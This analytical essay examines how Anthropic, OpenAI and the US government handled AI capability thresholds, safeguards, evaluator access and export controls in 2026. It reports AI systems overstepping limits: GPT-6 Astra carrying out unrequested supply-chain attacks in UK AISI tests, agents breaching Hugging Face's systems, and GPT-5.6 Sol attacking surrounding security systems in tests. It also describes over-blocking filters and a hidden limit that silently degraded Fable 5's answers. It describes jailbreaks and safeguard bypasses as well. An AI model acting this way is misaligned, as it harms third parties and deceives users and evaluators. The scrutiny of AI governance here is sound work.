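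Outside evaluators at METR had just challenged a conclusion that Anthropic reached under its framework. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published in May, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating. The evaluators had seen some unpublished material, and METR expected Anthropic to amend the public version of the report.

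Critics had far fewer grounds for challenging the hidden limit because, like the decision to withhold Mythos Preview, it did not depend on a threshold. A researcher who proved that Fable 5 was poor at designing training systems would not have shown that the limit should be removed. An outside body with the power to overturn threshold determinations would have had none to overturn. Safeguards that apply only to those determinations can therefore miss restrictions that a developer imposes for other safety reasons.

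### How hidden weakening spoils a test

Tests of whether a model can automate AI research use much the same kind of work as the hidden limit covered. Anthropic's own tests, for instance, include speeding up the training of a small language model. Suppose an outside evaluator had tried something similar on Fable 5 just after its release:

1. The evaluator asks Fable 5 to design a system for training a large language model across thousands of chips.
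2. The filter flags the request and weakens the answer.
3. The evaluator receives the answer without any notice and scores it as the model's best effort.
4. To be careful, the evaluator repeats the test. The same request is likely to trigger the same filter, so the new scores agree with the old ones. Repetition averages out random errors, but this error is not random.
5. The evaluator publishes a score that is too low, and other people use it to compare models or to judge how dangerous Fable 5 is.

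Some invented numbers show why the evaluator cannot correct the score afterwards. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the model solves at full strength, *d* the share it solves when weakened, and *f* the share of tasks that the filter flags. If the flagged tasks are no harder than the others, then:

recorded score = (1 − *f*) × *p* + *f* × *d*

If the model solves 60% of tasks at full strength and 20% when weakened, and the filter flags half the tasks, the recorded score is 40%. A worse model with no filter could also score 40%. The evaluator knows only the final score, which many combinations of *p*, *d* and *f* would produce.

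When a filter is visible, the evaluator knows *f* and can set the flagged tasks aside, report 60% on the others, and state that half of the test remains undone. The gap in the evidence is serious, but readers know about it. For example, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 84.3% and the less restricted Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety filter and fell back to Opus 4.8, which gives readers a likely explanation for the difference. Anthropic gave no separate Fable 5 score for another test, which involves reconstructing programs, because its cyber filters block the task.

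The estimate of 0.03% of traffic is little reassurance to evaluators because it is an average over all users, most of whom never ask how to train a frontier model. For someone testing that ability, the affected share could be most of the test. Because no notice appeared, even evaluators whom the filter never affected could not tell whether a poor result on an AI-development task came from the filter or from the model's own limits.

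Hidden weakening also makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic had decided that the model fell short of its threshold for AI research, and outsiders who tested the public version might have agreed because the hidden limit had weakened it. METR's result does not seem to have this flaw, since METR tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 and Anthropic described the limit as a safeguard on Fable 5. But most researchers did not have access to Mythos 5 for comparison.

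Anthropic depends on researchers who work with its public models. In its February risk report, it listed their work among the measures that help it catch sabotage by its models, and estimated that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers were looking for serious misbehaviour at any time. The hidden limit could have caused some of the behaviour they study. Anthropic said that early prototypes of the limit caused repeated reasoning failures, which an outsider would naturally have blamed on the model. It did not report the same problem in the version it launched.

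### What the critics objected to

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from people who usually disagree about AI safety. Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, was appalled to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion" and called Anthropic anti-science. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he wrote that the visible cyber and biology filters were frustrating but that Anthropic had every right to use them. He considered the limit on AI development the damaging part.

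Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, called the limit "secret sabotage". He thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour. The harm to Anthropic's credibility could outlast the limit, because the company will need the public to believe it the next time it calls a model dangerous.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that the policy did not fit its purpose. If the aim is to slow down AI that improves AI, he said, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then stop advancing and power would spread. Anthropic was instead using its best model for its own research and weakening it for others. Howard's proposal would slow progress only until someone else caught up, and the new leader would then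 have to accept the same rule. He also made clear that he did not want a slowdown. But he identified a real weakness in Anthropic's case, which is that the company was worried about the overall pace of AI development but exempted itself from the limits.

Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said that the model would become "a bit dumb" when people researching Alzheimer's disease needed help with AI. He probably overstated how far a limit on frontier language model work reached, and a medical researcher was more likely to run into the visible biology filter. His broader complaint, that concentrating such abilities in one company slows science, applies to both the limit and the filter.

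The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the restriction itself in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thought Anthropic had fully legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, even if some were competitive. A company can reasonably refuse to help its rivals, but secretly giving a customer a bad answer is much harder to defend.

### The reversal and what stayed restricted

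Anthropic explained its choice in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard by rephrasing a blocked request until it gets through, so the developer has to spend time making the filter robust. People can't tell when a hidden safeguard is acting, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, release the model sooner, and interfere with fewer innocent requests.

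This argument is sound for people trying to get around a filter, but honest evaluators need the same feedback, and the limit took it away from both groups. Anthropic had also accepted the risk of probing in cybersecurity and biology, where a successful evasion could help someone carry out an attack. It is hard to see why a danger of uncertain severity needed more secrecy than the dangers in those fields, unless speed was the main consideration, as Anthropic's statement suggests it was.

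Anthropic called its decision "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. By 11 June it had rewritten the relevant parts of the system card. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to Opus 4.8, and the user sees which model answered. Programmers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have another model take over automatically.

Fable 5 still would not help with frontier language-model development, and Willison thought Anthropic should have dropped that whole category of refusals. Goldman quotes a spokesperson's warning that users might see more false positives while the company refined its filters, so the visible limit might block more people and could be worse for ordinary developers than the hidden one. Evaluators benefited from the change because they could now tell which results to discard, but they still could not use Fable 5 to test the abilities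 that the filter covered.

Anthropic's description of this limit does not mention an exemption for researchers with a good reason to ask about frontier development. It is unclear whether the company would grant one on request, or how long the limit lasted. A separate suspension of Fable 5 followed days later. When Anthropic introduced the model's successor, Fable 5.1, in September, it named biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted fields.

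### Safety and competition pointed the same way

Four months before it released Fable 5, Anthropic had written about the danger of speeding up less careful developers, so it did not invent this reason to excuse the limit. In another report, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, the company wrote that slowing AI development would probably be good if it were possible. Anthropic also argues in the system card that a model with harmful aims of its own could sabotage research at another AI company, and that rivals who find Fable 5 less useful for research will give it fewer opportunities to do so.

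Anthropic's commercial interests favoured the same policy. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the limit helped to enforce that ban. Fortune (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion, and Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the release. One heading in the system card refers to "competitive use safeguards", but this is weak evidence of a commercial motive because the phrase probably just means safeguards against the use that the terms forbid.

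The design of the limit fits the competitive explanation slightly better. Anthropic said it was worried about developers with weak safeguards, but the filter it described reacted to the subject of a request, and Anthropic did not mention any check on who sent it. A rival with stricter safeguards than Anthropic's would apparently have received the same weakened answers. An innocent explanation is that an automated filter cannot easily check how careful a customer is.

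Secrecy would also have served either motive, because it would slow down careful rivals as well as reckless ones. A developer who is refused help can switch to another company's model, but one who unknowingly receives poor advice may build on it and lose weeks.

Anthropic's view of its own role makes the motives still harder to separate. In the February risk report, it argued that being a frontier company lets it develop safer practices and inform policymakers, although it did not think it should preserve that position under all circumstances. On this view, protecting Anthropic's lead also contributes to safety. An executive who sincerely believed that could approve the limit for both safety and competitive reasons, and even internal emails might not show which mattered more.

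Researchers who study how companies build frontier models were among the people most likely to trigger the limit, though nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the company aimed it at its critics. If the limit distorted these researchers' work in those first days, they would have trouble proving it, because the weakened answers looked like all the others.

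## GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra: OpenAI applies its own published criteria

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and limited Fable 5 for reasons outside its thresholds, so critics had no written standard to hold it to. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's decisions about hacking ability with rules it had already published. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined two cyber levels, High and Critical, and OpenAI applied each for the first time in 2026. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in February and declared its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to be Critical in September.

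### What each level requires

A model reaches a cyber level if it fits either of two descriptions.

| | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One description | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help |
| The other description | Automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal |
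| Needed before release | Security controls and safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Needed inside OpenAI | Safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |

A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions. The chief executive has the final say at both levels, subject to the board. OpenAI gave many examples of safeguards for the High level, such as identity checks on users and monitors that can stop a model mid-task. It gave none for Critical, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

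### GPT-5.3-Codex: High as a precaution

In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker has to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. For the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI staff looked at past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm, found that each had required the same three skills, and matched each skill with a test.

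| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional capture-the-flag puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| Working consistently | CVE-Bench: real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Running a whole operation | Cyber Range: attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for the High level, because the simulated networks were tidier than real ones and had no defenders to interrupt an attack. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High, but applied the High safeguards because it could not rule the level out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left out this doubt when he announced that the model "hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported.

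Readers could check some of this reasoning. OpenAI had decided that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short of High because it was not consistent enough. On the test linked to consistency, the two models differed by three percentage points. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three extra successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI's discussion of the tests gave no passing scores, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-5.2-Codex missed narrowly or by a lot. The improvement on simulated networks is much larger and supports the decision better.

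The security company Irregular also tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex. The model solved 86% of Irregular's network attack challenges, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 72% of its vulnerability research challenges, down from 75%. It solved none of the challenges in a harder set that required planning and running an attack in several stages. OpenAI could have used these results to argue that the model was not High, but it published them and declared the model High, which is some evidence that it was not looking for reasons to avoid the label.

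### Trusted access and false alarms

OpenAI let any logged-in user try the model's more advanced hacking functions, but monitored their conversations. An automated filter picked out those about cybersecurity, and a second model sorted them by risk. Users who often made high-risk requests, such as asking for complex exploits, had to verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber to keep their access. The programme supported work such as authorised penetration testing, malware analysis and looking for vulnerabilities. It was much more open than Project Glasswing, which admitted organisations according to the importance of their software.

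The company expected to hinder legitimate security researchers. It routed some high-risk requests to a less capable model and could restrict or ban an account. It also published the second monitor's performance on a deliberately difficult set of examples. About 37.1% of the user prompts and 24.1% of the model answers that the monitor flagged were actually high-risk or harmful, and the rest were false alarms.

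These percentages do not apply directly to everyday use. Ordinary requests are easier to sort than the test examples, which should reduce false alarms, but real attacks are also rarer than in the test, so false alarms make up a larger share of what the monitor flags. OpenAI had chosen to catch as many dangerous requests as possible, even if that meant blocking some harmless ones. The monitor still missed 22% of the dangerous prompts in the test.

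Rerouting makes the model harder to measure. OpenAI did not describe any notice to users when it switched models. Without a notice, an evaluator could record the weaker model's answers as GPT-5.3-Codex's own, much as Fable 5's hidden limit could have spoiled a test. Trusted Access for Cyber was only a partial remedy, because OpenAI designed it for defenders. A member who repeatedly requested clearly harmful output, even to test the safeguards, could lose access.

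Testers with special permission could do this kind of work. UK AISI received a version with the monitor set to block dangerous content, and in about 10 hours it built a universal jailbreak, a message that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak worked on 77.8% of the forbidden requests OpenAI supplied. OpenAI reported this result in its system card and released the model anyway, arguing that such jailbreaks were hard to find and that its account monitoring would still catch people who used them.

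### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of the release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have the required safeguards against a misaligned model. It also alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53, which makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026) reported the complaint and the company's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

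OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a High cyber model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. In a note added to the system card on the day of release, OpenAI had called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

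The disputed condition appears in the framework, but in a different column of the table from the requirement. In the risks column, OpenAI wrote that a model able to bypass the company's controls could undermine its other protections "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". In the safeguards column, it required protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use and did not repeat the condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

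OpenAI's reading has some support. The framework describes the safeguards as specific to each risk, so a condition on the risk could reasonably limit the safeguard too. An appendix also lists a lack of autonomous ability as one way to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. But the critics have the better case on the wording alone, since the list of requirements contains no exception.

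Even on its own reading, OpenAI had limited evidence for the exception. The appendix suggests that a company claiming a lack of autonomy should support the claim with tests of long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests of this kind and relied on substitutes and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project noted that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. CAISI, the American government's testing body, had seen GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. However, the model's failure on Irregular's hardest challenges suggests that it could not yet carry out a complicated attack alone.

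OpenAI also applied two standards of proof to the same model. It treated the model as High in hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but it decided that the extra safeguards for autonomy were unnecessary because it did not yet have evidence of that ability. Applying the first standard to autonomy would probably have led to the opposite decision. The framework does not specify which standard to use, so OpenAI could be more cautious about safeguards that affect customers than about those that affect its own staff.

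OpenAI was already monitoring how its staff used the model, but only after the fact. It wrote in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. Its defence therefore depended mainly on how it read the framework.

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Still, without any access to the model, the Midas Project used OpenAI's own documents to identify a specific duty that the company had arguably breached, and OpenAI had to respond on the basis of those documents. Anthropic's critics could not do this in the Mythos Preview and Fable 5 cases.

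### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

Astra put the higher level to use for the first time. The events followed within a month:

- **7 August.** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.
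- **18 August.** OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.
- **28 August.** OpenAI restarted that run under new security requirements.
- **1 September.** In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company declared the model Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release.
- **3 September.** OpenAI began to release Astra to selected customers, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), with wider access to follow.

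The framework seems to have restrained the company somewhat. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It estimated that such monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. But the criteria were only one cause of the delays. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, and OpenAI linked the two-week pause to that incident.

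For the Critical decision, OpenAI published evidence that readers could compare with the definition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. While working on that set, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it took control of a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

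The results are impressive, but the definition refers to "many" critical systems and flaws of "all severity levels", and OpenAI described attacks on only one browser and one operating system in detail. Either it had more evidence than it published or it did not read "many" very strictly. A sceptic could argue that OpenAI had not proven Astra to be Critical, and a supporter could answer that nobody should wait for a model to break into a dozen such systems before acting. Both would at least be arguing about the same definition, which OpenAI wrote in 2025.

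The rule that development must halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards is harder to evaluate. By the time the company declared Astra Critical, it had restarted its largest run and considered its safeguards sufficient. That may be how the rule should work, since the company had used August to prepare. But *Path to Astra* describes the safeguards without stating the standard they had to meet. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, but readers cannot tell whether 85% would have delayed the release. A commentator had already written in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice against misuse.

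OpenAI limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Everyone else would get a version with stricter refusals, and accounts that OpenAI considered risky would face more of them. It expected these safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security. OpenAI had measured Astra's exploit scores with Daybreak Blue access, so an ordinary user who repeated those tests would be testing a more restricted model.

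### What outsiders found in Astra

On 7 August OpenAI promised to let government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra's abilities. It also said it would recommend security controls to outside testers for their riskier experiments, a sensible precaution for a model that might break out of a test environment. In *Path to Astra* the company mentioned external attempts to defeat its safeguards but did not name the people who made them.

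UK AISI tested Astra in simulation before its release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), AISI reported on 28 September that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the real target relies on, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked it to, and the victims were outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

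OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. The company called Astra its "most aligned model to date" and reported that it was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. In one experiment, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

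Both sets of results could be accurate. The scenarios differed, and a model can behave well in one and badly in another. UK AISI's figures also count completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as willingness:

share of runs with a completed attack = share of runs in which the model tries × share of tries that succeed

Suppose both models tried the attack in 30% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol would complete it in 6.3% of runs if about one try in five succeeded, and Astra would complete it in 29.2% if nearly every try did. Astra would be more skilled but no more inclined to attack. The completion rates alone cannot rule this out. But the distinction would matter little to a company whose software Astra had tampered with. OpenAI's experiment also did not indicate that the newer model might do worse on any such measure.

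Astra is therefore a counterexample to the simplest form of the worry that danger findings suppress outside scrutiny. Although OpenAI had declared the model Critical, a government institute tested it without its main cyber filters and published a result that embarrassed the company. The result appeared 25 days after the release began, too late for customers to consider it before the launch.

Private evaluators may have less freedom than UK AISI. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes terms that predate both determinations. Outside assessors could get versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's written reasoning. In return, they signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. Under one sample clause, an assessor's work with a model stayed confidential if OpenAI had not publicly released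 the model by the planned publication date. Another clause let researchers publish results from a generally available version without approval.

A version with its refusals removed does not normally become generally available. Under terms like these, OpenAI could therefore block publication of the tests that best check a threshold determination. If it declared a model too dangerous to release at all, the test results would stay confidential too. OpenAI has reason to review reports, since a careless one could expose a working attack or a trade secret. It also says that payment never depends on an assessor's findings, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after review. But requiring approval for factual accuracy as well as security gives the company more control than it needs to keep attacks secret.

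OpenAI describes its work with UK AISI and CAISI separately from these contracts, so the same terms may not apply to the two institutes. A government institute also depends less on a developer's money. A small evaluator with the same 29.2% figure might not have been able to publish it as easily.

### When a developer rewrites its own criteria

Published criteria restrain a developer only until it changes them, and OpenAI can change its own without any outsider's agreement. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, as with a threshold determination.

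The 2025 edition had already removed persuasion as a category of danger. The first version of the framework set a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument entirely unpersuasive. After the change, critics who believed a model was dangerously persuasive had no threshold to cite.

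In February 2026 Anthropic changed its pledge to pause development if it found a danger and lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic feared that pausing would let careless rivals set the pace, which was a real argument for the change. But the pledge was most valuable when competition made it hard to keep, and Anthropic removed it in those circumstances.

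OpenAI announced another rewrite in August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the rewrite to both the breach and Astra nearing the Critical level. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said the rewrite was part of a wider tightening of standards and that much of the framework dated from 2023. A framework that nobody could amend would have preserved a gap that the breach had exposed. OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools.

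OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, it was still describing the changes as future work. It may have made smaller revisions in the meantime, because SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) described a 29-page framework, and the April 2025 edition had 21 pages. The definition of Critical that OpenAI used on 1 September was nearly identical to the 2025 wording, so the company did not soften the cyber threshold between suspecting that Astra had crossed it and deciding that it had.

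A developer can also change what a rule means without editing it. OpenAI's note in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, published on release day, narrowed a requirement that would otherwise have applied to that model. The company may well have intended the narrower meaning all along. Outsiders cannot check this, and they would have had more reason to believe it if OpenAI had published the clarification before it had a model that needed it. Developers could avoid this suspicion by judging each model under the version of the rules in force when testing began and applying new readings only to later models. They would still need an exception for urgent changes that tighten the rules.

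### What critics can contest

In these two cases, published criteria worked best where they set a definite duty. The Midas Project could point to a missing safeguard, and anyone can compare successive editions of a framework to see which promises were removed. Critics could also ask whether attacks on two systems amounted to "many", but the answer depended on how cautious they thought OpenAI should be.

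The framework left OpenAI to decide how much proof it needed, how to weigh conflicting test results and when the remaining risk was small enough. More precise criteria would help with some of these decisions. For instance, OpenAI could publish the passing scores for its tests before it runs them, and the refusal rate it requires for release. Scores could not replace judgement entirely, because a model may do well on a test without being able to attack a defended network.

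OpenAI's framework contains almost no criteria for access. OpenAI gives examples of how to establish that a user is trustworthy, but does not promise places to independent researchers or protect testers who already have access. The Midas Project could cite a requirement when it believed OpenAI had skipped a safeguard, but a researcher whom OpenAI left out of Astra's first group of testers would have no comparable rule to cite, even if the Critical finding was correct.

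## Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.1: the US government decides who gets access

In 2026 the US government intervened three times in decisions about access that developers had previously made alone. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and then had OpenAI limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. In September it asked both companies to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Unlike the developers, a government does not sell AI models, so it has no commercial reason to keep critics away from them.

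### The June directive

Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after it released the two models. Such directives restrict what a country's companies may supply to foreigners. This one barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models and kept its others online. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in US use of export controls on AI.

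According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fable 5, the public model, was the restricted Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, so anyone who could remove those safeguards completely would have had access to Mythos 5.

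The public saw almost none of the evidence. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the officials' letter gave no details of their concern and that they had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic had to infer which report had prompted the order. Amazon's paper remained private, but Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who created the Pentagon's first programme for rewarding people who report flaws. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it, and that it should never have triggered an export control. She is well qualified to judge and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but Anthropic chose her to read the paper.

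### What Anthropic disputed

Anthropic accepted that the Amazon researchers had got past a safeguard but denied that this made the model dangerous. Its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak. The company considered Amazon's method narrow and argued that if governments recalled a model over every narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything.

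Anthropic's best argument was that the method gave an attacker nothing new. When Anthropic repeated the tasks on weaker models, several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the one exploit demonstration. If these results are right, taking Fable 5 offline did not keep the demonstrated abilities from anyone.

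These tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated, and someone else might have pushed their method further. Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the method only got through requests within that margin. Outsiders could not check this claim while Fable 5 was offline. They could try the tasks on GPT-5.5, but they had to trust Anthropic for Fable 5's results.

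Officials may have known more than they disclosed. They had just learned of a gap in the safeguards of a model whose less restricted form was, by Anthropic's account, better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. A short pause to examine the gap would follow the same reasoning as a "cannot rule out" determination. But the government kept the controls on for 18 days, and a longer pause needs better evidence. Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined both the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

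### What Anthropic conceded

The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. By Anthropic's account, the filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which partly supports Moussouris's earlier warning that any attempted fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

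Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give designated government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic engineers to help them.
- It would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it built in response.
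- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out his own terms in a letter seen by Reuters. According to DW, he lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for "Mythos, Fable and future models". He kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

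The first promise should increase scrutiny, because government testers would see important models and their safeguards before the public did. But the government chooses those testers, and Anthropic did not promise similar access to universities or foreign institutes. It did invite security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 for its review.

The dispute also showed that there was no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily someone could discover the method. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion. If such a scale had been in place on 12 June, officials would have had to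 give a score that others could dispute. However, the companies drafting the scale would benefit from a lenient one.

### The security researchers' letter

Two days after the directive, 54 security practitioners signed an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. In the letter, *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), Alex Stamos, Derek Abdine and the other signatories asked the government to lift the controls and commit to "an open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks. SC Media later counted 126 signatures, including those of at least 26 current and former heads of security.

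The signatories disagreed about whether the government should regulate AI. If it did, they wanted rules that were based on scientific evaluations, informed by industry and academia, and made through a democratic process. They also asked for transparent enforcement that gives companies time to fix problems, and for restrictions no greater than public safety requires.

Their testimony on the technical question has limits. Moussouris, who signed the letter, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper. Many of them used these models at work and wanted them back. Many also used models like GPT-5.5 or Kimi every day, so they could judge what those models could do much better than they could judge what Amazon had found. But their requests about procedure do not depend on the paper. Even if the officials were right about the danger, they could have published their reasons once Anthropic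 had blocked the method.

The episode may also discourage the testing that critics of developer secrecy want. Amazon's researchers tested a public model and found a weakness, and the government's response left everyone without access to the model. Another team might hesitate to report what it finds, especially if its own work depends on access.

### ENISA's lost invitation

The EU agency ENISA had an invitation to join Project Glasswing. Techzine reported that ENISA learned in the week of the directive that it could no longer get access. Some existing members, including the industrial security company Dragos, could still use the older Mythos Preview, which the government had not explicitly mentioned in its order.

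It is unclear who excluded ENISA. Anthropic may have read the order as covering the agency, or it may have avoided supplying a foreign body days after the government forced two of its models offline. Techzine inferred that Anthropic was deciding case by case, with the export rules in mind, but nobody published the criteria. ENISA therefore could not tell whether to ask the US government or Anthropic for access.

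American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for the foreign members of Glasswing at the end of the month. UK AISI was testing the model by late July, so at least one foreign government body had access by then.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved customers

On the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol. At the administration's request, it released the model only to about 20 customers the administration had approved, according to The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI did not name the customers. It said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default" and expected to release the model more widely within weeks.

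President Trump had signed an executive order earlier in June that let the government vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was officially voluntary, and the government was still working out the procedure. But officials had forced a rival's models offline two weeks before, so OpenAI had good reason to doubt that it could freely refuse a request.

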